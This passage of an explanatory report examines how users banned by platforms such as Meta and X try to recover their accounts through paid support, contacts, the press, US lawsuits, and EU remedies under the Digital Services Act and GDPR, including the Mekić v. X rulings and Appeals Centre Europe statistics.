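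The Board similarly recommends letting users write their own reasons, see the justification for the ban and claim an exception such as satire or news reporting. It also suggests a dashboard that shows past violations and the progress of an appeal, even after a ban. These changes could improve decisions as well as trust, because they give reviewers the explanation that a flagged picture lacks.

### Paying, knowing somebody, or calling a reporter

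When ordinary appeals fail, people look for another way to reach a person. Meta sells one through Meta Verified, a monthly subscription that includes support and has apparently helped some users. A creator with the subscription told CBC that others had lost their accounts in earlier years because they didn't have this option and couldn't reach anybody.

According to *Meta a supprimé tous ses comptes Facebook et Instagram* (2026), Ault opened a backup Instagram account and paid for the US$14.99 plan, but she got another chatbot, which closed her request with a message that she had reached her support limit. Meta's page lists the option of a call from a person only for the $149.99 and $499.99 monthly plans. Some people who commented to the Oversight Board had also opened new accounts to buy support, and Meta then disabled those accounts for evading the original ban.

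Charging users for a chance to have a company's own mistake corrected is much harder to defend than charging for faster advice on advertising, which is reasonable. The people who most need a correction may have just lost their income, and the fee weakens the company's incentive to improve free appeals.

Personal contacts can work better than money. Google DeepMind employees took up Noah Dunnagan's case after his complaint spread on X. The journalist who was threatened on Instagram got Meta to act by complaining to employees she knew, and the Board pointed out that someone without such connections would have had no recourse. Her case shows that victims need a working route to a human reviewer as much as banned users do.

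The remaining way to recover an account is through the press. This was already happening in 2022, when Meta returned a woman's accounts after GeekWire asked its press office about her (*Facebook user's quest to recover hacked business account*). Kline and Blake got theirs back after WMAR-2 News contacted the company, and Meta restored some of the accounts that the Times had raised with it.

When a reporter calls and Meta then restores an account it had accused of child exploitation, it is hard to believe that Meta still thinks the accusation is true. Someone with enough authority probably looked at the evidence properly for the first time. Still, a restoration after a reporter's call does not prove that the ban was wrong, since a company may only want to avoid bad publicity.

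ABC7 News gave Meta a list of about 70 account names in August 2025, and Meta said on August 15 that its teams were working through it. The station then asked four more times how many accounts Meta had restored and got no answer, according to ABC7 News' *More Facebook, Instagram accounts falsely linked to predatory behavior restored*. The station was still receiving large numbers of requests for help and could not handle them all.

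Journalists also choose cases that make good stories. A great-grandmother or a children's gym attracts sympathy, while an innocent user with a criminal record or an unpopular opinion may not. People who don't speak the language of a major news organisation are even less likely to get coverage. Publicised cases are therefore likely to be more sympathetic and more successful than the average wrongful ban.

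## Legal remedies for users

In the United States, a user who sues over a closed account nearly always loses, usually before the court considers whether the ban was a mistake. Users in the European Union have much stronger formal rights, including the right to have a complaint decided by more than software alone, but they often can't make the platform act on the result.

### Why American suits usually fail

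Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 federal law, bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information that someone else provided. It is best known for protecting platforms from suits over what their users post. Courts also apply it to suits over takedowns, because deciding what to leave out is part of publishing.

A 2026 ruling against the influencers Andrew and Tristan Tate is typical. Instagram had closed six of their accounts for promoting dangerous individuals or organisations or for inciting misogyny. The brothers sued Meta for $50 million, according to IBTimes UK's *Court Junks Andrew Tate's Lawsuit Against Meta* (2026), and Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley dismissed the case on 28 April. Section 230 protects a company once a court accepts three points. Technology & Marketing Law Blog's *Meta Defeats Two More Account Termination/Content Removal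 Lawsuits* (2026) sets out how the judge applied them: Meta runs an online service, the brothers provided the information at issue (the accounts), and their claims challenged Meta's decision to exclude that information, which is a publisher's decision.

Under that test, it does not matter whether the ban was right or how carefully the company decided. A father banned because a classifier misclassified his medical photos would face the same obstacle as the Tates.

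The Tate brothers argued that section 230 doesn't protect platforms from claims for breach of contract. They had some basis for this, because in 2009 a federal appeals court let Cecilia Barnes sue Yahoo over an employee's alleged promise to remove fake profiles of her. Yahoo's duty in that case came from the promise and not from its role as a publisher. But Judge Corley found that the Tates were really complaining about Meta's refusal to publish them, and that they had not identified a promise anyway. At the hearing, their lawyer searched through documents and could not find a term that guaranteed notice or an appeal. Platforms write these terms themselves and generally reserve broad rights to close accounts, so most users probably wouldn't find one either.

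The brothers' free-speech claim failed because the First Amendment restricts the government, and Meta is a private company. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the US Supreme Court indicated that a platform's choices about which posts to show in a feed can be protected expression. A court that ordered a platform to carry a user's posts might therefore violate the platform's own First Amendment rights.

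Technology & Marketing Law Blog counts dozens of failed lawsuits by users over account bans and content takedowns. Law360's *9th Circ. Backs Meta In Publisher's Appeal Over Account Ban* reports that the federal appeals court covering California upheld the dismissal of a Canadian news site's contract claim over its cancelled Facebook account.

### Suits that got further, and suits against Meta

Twitter banned the journalist Alex Berenson in 2021 over posts about Covid-19 vaccines. He alleged that a Twitter vice-president had given him personal assurances about how the company would treat his posts, a kind of promise the Tates lacked. He also alleged that Twitter had then ignored both those assurances and its own five-strike policy. In April 2022 a federal judge dismissed most of his suit but let the contract claims go ahead. Twitter settled that summer and restored his account. Few users have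 written assurances from a vice-president, so the case helps hardly anyone banned by automated systems.

Small-claims courts have sometimes helped users recover their accounts. In 2024, Engadget reported on five people who had sued Meta in small-claims court over lost accounts, three of whom got at least one account back. Suing seems to have helped mainly because a lawyer at Meta had to look at the case. However, the results of five people who spoke to a reporter can't establish a success rate.

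Some recent suits concern Meta's handling of accounts more than its judgement of posts. In a class action over hacked Facebook accounts, users accuse the company of failing to help them get back in. MLex's *Meta moves to dismiss third amended complaint in class action* (2026) reports that Meta asked the judge in April to dismiss the case, arguing that its terms don't guarantee access to an account. A claim like this may have a slightly better chance against section 230, since a company can return an account to its owner without deciding what to publish, but the users still need to find a promise in Meta's terms.

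Joe Thomas, who sells epoxy countertops in South Carolina, sued Meta in a county court in November 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *Man Sues Meta After Muse AI Agent Linked Pages Disabled* (2026), which relays a report by 404 Media, he had let Meta's own AI agent, Muse, post videos on his business pages. Meta's moderation system then flagged the agent as a suspected hacker and disabled the pages. Thomas says he lost at least $25,000 worth of work and is seeking $75,000. If his account is right, one of Meta's automated systems mistook another for an intruder, which is not obviously unlawful.

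TechIssuesToday's *Meta ban wave class action lawsuit brewing* reports that Wesley Cornwell, a Minnesota attorney, was taking up the cause of users banned in the 2025 wave, especially small businesses. Any resulting lawsuit would have to overcome the obstacles that defeated the Tates.

A complaint to a state attorney general is free, but the office doesn't have to act on it. Cheryl Gilson, who owns a printing business in Massachusetts, filed one after Meta suspended her accounts in 2024, following what she suspects was an attempted hack. She told Boston 25 News that she had lost several thousand dollars in sales, and she was still locked out in early 2026.

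### Three steps under the Digital Services Act

In the European Union, the DSA entitles a banned user to receive an explanation, file an internal complaint and have an independent body review the ban. Camille Hanson, the English teacher whose accounts Meta closed in March 2026, lives in Portugal, so she should have had access to all three.

Article 17 requires the platform to send a statement of reasons by the date the penalty takes effect. The statement must describe the penalty, the facts behind it and the rule the user allegedly broke. It must also disclose whether software found the content or made the decision, and explain how to challenge the decision. Hanson learned only that Meta was accusing her of fraud and deception; she was never told which post was the problem. If that is all she received, the notice seems to fall short of what the law requires.

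Under Article 20 of the EU's Digital Services Act, Hanson has at least six months to complain to the platform, free of charge. Qualified staff must supervise the decision, and the platform may not make it "solely" by automated means. The platform must act in good time but has no fixed deadline. Meta refused Hanson's appeal after a week. If software alone refused it, Meta broke the law, but she has no easy way to find out.

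The Act doesn't specify how much the human reviewer has to do. Spending ten seconds approving the software's decision might satisfy the wording of the rule but would hardly serve its purpose. Read literally, the rule also forbids software from granting a complaint by itself, which would delay the most obvious corrections without benefiting the user. A platform could probably avoid this delay by reversing an obvious mistake on its own initiative before it rules on the complaint.

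Under Article 21, Hanson could then take the dispute to any certified body that covers the platform and the type of case. One is Appeals Centre Europe in Dublin, which is free for users and, according to Stanford Center for Internet and Society's *What we can learn from the first Digital Services Act*, started with a grant from the trust that funds the Oversight Board. If she applied ten days after the ban, Meta would have until about day 40 to send the disputed content. At the centre's average of 65 days, she would get a decision around day 75.

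| Step | Time limit | Cost to the user | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statement of reasons (Article 17) | Due by the date the penalty takes effect | None | Explains the penalty |
| Internal complaint (Article 20) | At least 6 months to complain; no fixed deadline for the answer | None | The platform must reverse a decision it finds unjustified |
| Dispute body (Article 21) | Normally 90 days to decide, or up to 180 for very complex cases | None or a nominal fee | The platform must engage in good faith but need not obey |
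| Court | Depends on the country | Court fees and perhaps a lawyer | Binding |

If the user wins, the platform pays the dispute body's fees. A user who loses doesn't have to pay the platform's costs unless the user clearly acted in bad faith. These terms are generous to users and should encourage platforms to settle weak cases early. But even a user who wins at the third step may not get the account back.

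### What happens to banned users in practice

Internal complaints correct far more mistakes than any other remedy. According to the Commission's figures, they led to nearly 50 million reversals in the DSA's first two years.

Dispute bodies handle far fewer cases. Appeals Centre Europe received more than 24,000 disputes in the year to March 2026 and decided about 10,300, according to its *Transparency Report* (2026). It examined the content in only 2,907 of the decided cases and overturned the platform's decision in 59% of those. In the other 7,378, the platform didn't supply the content, so the centre ruled for the user by default.

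| Dispute | Decided after seeing the content | Platform overturned | Decided by default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account suspended | Fewer than 150 | 35% | About 5,000 |
| Content removed | Nearly 600 | 52% | About 1,200 |
| Content left up | More than 2,100 | 63% | About 1,100 |

The default figure for suspended accounts is the total minus the other two figures. Most of the decisions behind the 59% were about content that somebody wanted removed, and about half of all the cases the centre examined concerned alleged hate speech that a platform had left up. The relevant figure for a banned user is therefore 35%, though even that may not be representative. Platforms may find it easier to produce the offending post when the ban was justified, while users may be more likely to pursue a dispute when it wasn't.

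A default decision favours the user, but it gives the platform little reason to restore the account because nobody has examined whether the ban was wrong. Appeals Centre Europe received over 4,600 eligible disputes about suspended Facebook and Instagram accounts, and Meta sent the content in fewer than 100. Platforms sometimes said they couldn't find the content or sent only the short biography from the user's profile. In other cases they argued that bans for repeated violations fell outside Article 21, which the centre says is incorrect.

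Part of the problem may be that the centre asks for the last piece of content that supposedly broke the rules, but a ban over a strange login or a link to another account may not involve any content. Most of the eligible suspensions were for breaches of "account policies", which could well include such bans. To review them, the centre would need evidence of the login or link, which platforms guard closely.

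The centre also refuses disputes about child sexual abuse material, hacked accounts, impersonation and copyright. That excludes many of the people with the most to lose, including parents in Mark's position and users whose accounts were misused by a hacker. Of the more than 14,000 requests it received about suspended accounts, only a little over 5,000 were within its scope. Other certified bodies may accept some of the rest.

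The process can work when the centre sees the content. TikTok banned a Romanian user for a post that the centre found was not hate speech, and TikTok carried out the decision. A Czech photographer who disputed the removal of an artistic nude in December 2025 got the picture back in March 2026. But of the more than 1,000 decisions the centre issued in cases brought by groups that campaign against hate speech, it knew of only a handful that platforms had implemented.

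Compliance seems to depend heavily on the company. User Rights, another certified body, measured how often platforms ended up handling content as it had recommended. The rate was nearly 90% for TikTok and around 13% for Meta's platforms, according to DSA Observatory's *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*. These figures include cases in which User Rights agreed with the platform, so Meta's rate in the cases it lost could be even lower.

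Few people know about out-of-court dispute settlement bodies, which Appeals Centre Europe has called "Europe's best-kept-secret", as Dawn reported in 2025. If platforms refuse about 58 million complaints a year, as the European Commission's totals suggest, the centre hears roughly one dispute for every 2,400 refusals. The comparison is rough because the centre covers only six platforms and other bodies also take cases. Still, such a small number is hard to explain unless many users don't know the bodies exist, are discouraged or don't care enough to continue.

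YouTube sent the centre no content in its first reporting period but has since signed a data-sharing agreement. Creators could already challenge removals through YouTube's own appeals, as a spokesperson told Courthouse News, but Article 21 is meant to let somebody outside the company check the result.

The European Commission can put more pressure on a platform than a dispute body can. It opened proceedings against Meta in 2024, partly over the company's complaint system. In October 2025 it preliminarily found that Facebook and Instagram did not appear to let users explain their appeals or attach supporting evidence. Meta denied breaking the law. A preliminary finding carries no penalty, but a final one can bring a fine of up to 6% of a company's worldwide annual turnover.

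### Automated decisions and Mekić v. X

Europeans can also use data protection law. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision made solely by automated means if it has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. This right has exceptions, such as when the decision is necessary for a contract. Even then, the company must let the person obtain human intervention, give their side and contest the decision.

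On 11 October 2023 Danny Mekić, a Dutch legal academic, criticised an EU plan to scan private messages for child abuse material in a post on X (formerly Twitter). The post contained the Dutch word for child pornography, and X's software flagged it and hid his account from searches. Users call this a shadow ban because the company doesn't announce it. Mekić found out from other users. X lifted the restriction five days later, after a further review found it unjustified, without telling him. When he asked X for his data, the company referred him to its privacy policy.

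In July 2024 the Amsterdam District Court ruled that X's decision to restrict Mekić was solely automated (Rechtbank Amsterdam, 2024). X had argued that it wasn't, because people had chosen the system's settings. The court held that a person must take part in the decision to restrict the particular user. That person must have the authority to change the decision and must consider all the relevant information. This test is useful because a reviewer who only confirms the software's decision would not meet it.

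The court also found that the restriction affected Mekić significantly. He used the account professionally, so being harder to find could cost him work. A suspected link to child abuse could also have led to a report to the American clearing house and trouble entering the United States, although the court did not find that X had reported him.

The ruling did not forbid automated restrictions, and the judge accepted that X could restrict an account while it investigated. But she found that X should have told Mekić about the automated decision and the factors behind it so that he could challenge it. She gave the company a month to provide this information, with a penalty of €4,000 for each day it was late.

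Mekić won a parallel case under the DSA the next day. Leerssen (2024), in *The DSA’s first shadow banning case*, explains that X had breached Article 17 by not giving proper reasons for hiding his account. Mekić represented himself in a European small-claims procedure and received the $1.87 he had asked for, which was his subscription fee for the days when his account was hidden. The court also refused to enforce a term that let X change his access to the service at will, because EU consumer law forbids companies to suspend a service without a valid reason. American users have found it much harder to challenge such terms successfully.

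In June 2024, the Ghent Court of Appeal in Belgium went further on Article 22 when it ruled on a shadow ban that Meta had imposed on a politician, Tom Vandendriessche. *Belgian case regarding payment of damages for shadowbanning a politician by META* (Stolle, 2024) reports that the court found the ban unlawful because Vandendriessche had no way to contest it and Meta had not shown that a person was involved. The court also held that deleting individual posts did not affect him significantly enough for Article 22 to apply. He received about €27,000, partly because he had paid for advertisements to reach his own followers.

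If hiding an account is a significant effect, closing one that someone depends on for income presumably is too. Article 22 of the GDPR may therefore help people who have lost an account more than people who have lost a post. However, neither ruling binds courts in other countries, and a company can avoid the article by properly involving a person in each decision.

Mekić's case also shows how long an individual can wait. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled on 14 April 2026, two and a half years after a five-day restriction on his account. X had released its internal notes on the account with large parts blacked out, claiming trade secrets. The court read the full notes and rejected most of those claims, according to ICTRecht's *Data & Privacy Case Law Blog* (2026). It let X withhold employees' names and the exact times of automated actions, since those times could help people who run bots.

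*Antwoorden Kamervragen over de rechtelijke uitspraak* (van Bruggen, 2026), the Dutch state secretary's answers to questions from members of parliament, confirms that X had to comply with the ruling immediately but describes enforcement as a matter between the parties. The members pointed out that the Dutch consumer regulator had turned down Mekić's request for enforcement, partly because he was already suing. A user without his expertise would probably have given up sooner.

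### Individual hearings or oversight of the system

Platforms argue that they make millions of decisions a day and can't consider each one carefully. X told the Amsterdam court that having to explain each one was disproportionate. The court rejected this argument because the DSA has no general exception for scale. Leerssen has raised the same concern, but considers it mostly theoretical as long as platforms explain so little.

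The concern is more serious for outside review. If users took 1% of the refused complaints to dispute bodies, that would be about 580,000 cases a year, over 50 times as many as Appeals Centre Europe decided. If the bodies charged platforms €100 a case, the platforms could afford the €58 million, but the bodies would struggle to find enough qualified people, and their reviews could become as hurried as the platforms' own.

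In *Content Moderation as Systems Thinking* (Harvard Law Review, 2022), Stanford law professor Evelyn Douek argues that regulators are wrong to concentrate on individual cases. She thinks the most important choices come long before any appeal, when a company decides which tools to use, where to set its thresholds and which kind of mistake to tolerate. An appeal can correct one result of those choices without changing them. People who appeal are also an unrepresentative group, so a company that learns only from them may fix the wrong things. Douek would require platforms to publish moderation plans, report on how they followed them, and separate the staff who enforce the rules from those who handle growth or lobbying.

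Several of the failures in earlier sections support her view. Successful appeals did not remove the Colombian police cartoon from Meta's database, and human review did not lift Discord's mistaken bans. Agarwal and colleagues, who work at Meta, write that human effort has moved from deciding cases to measuring how well software decides them. If so, an outsider who examines only individual cases will miss much of what the company's staff now do.

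*Of Systems Thinking and Straw Men*, a reply to Douek in the same journal by Kate Klonick, another law professor, objects to Douek's picture of earlier scholarship as preoccupied with individual posts. A more practical objection is that a platform can meet a reasonable error target and still refuse to reopen the account of a father whom the police have cleared. A low overall error rate gives him no remedy, and his claim to be heard doesn't depend on how many other people the software has misjudged.

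Regulators who audit systems also need reliable data, and the EU's transparency records are badly flawed. Individual cases can reveal what company statistics leave out. Mekić's request for his own data eventually exposed internal moderation notes that X had tried to hide, and the European Commission has received information about patterns in the Appeals Centre's disputes for its work on systemic risks. The DSA partly combines system audits with individual cases by listing the implementation of dispute bodies' decisions as one way a large platform can reduce those risks.

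Platforms close long-used accounts far less often than they delete posts, so the volume of moderation decisions is a much weaker reason to deny the owners of those accounts a hearing. A platform could reasonably give them one even if it can't do so for everybody whose comment it deletes.
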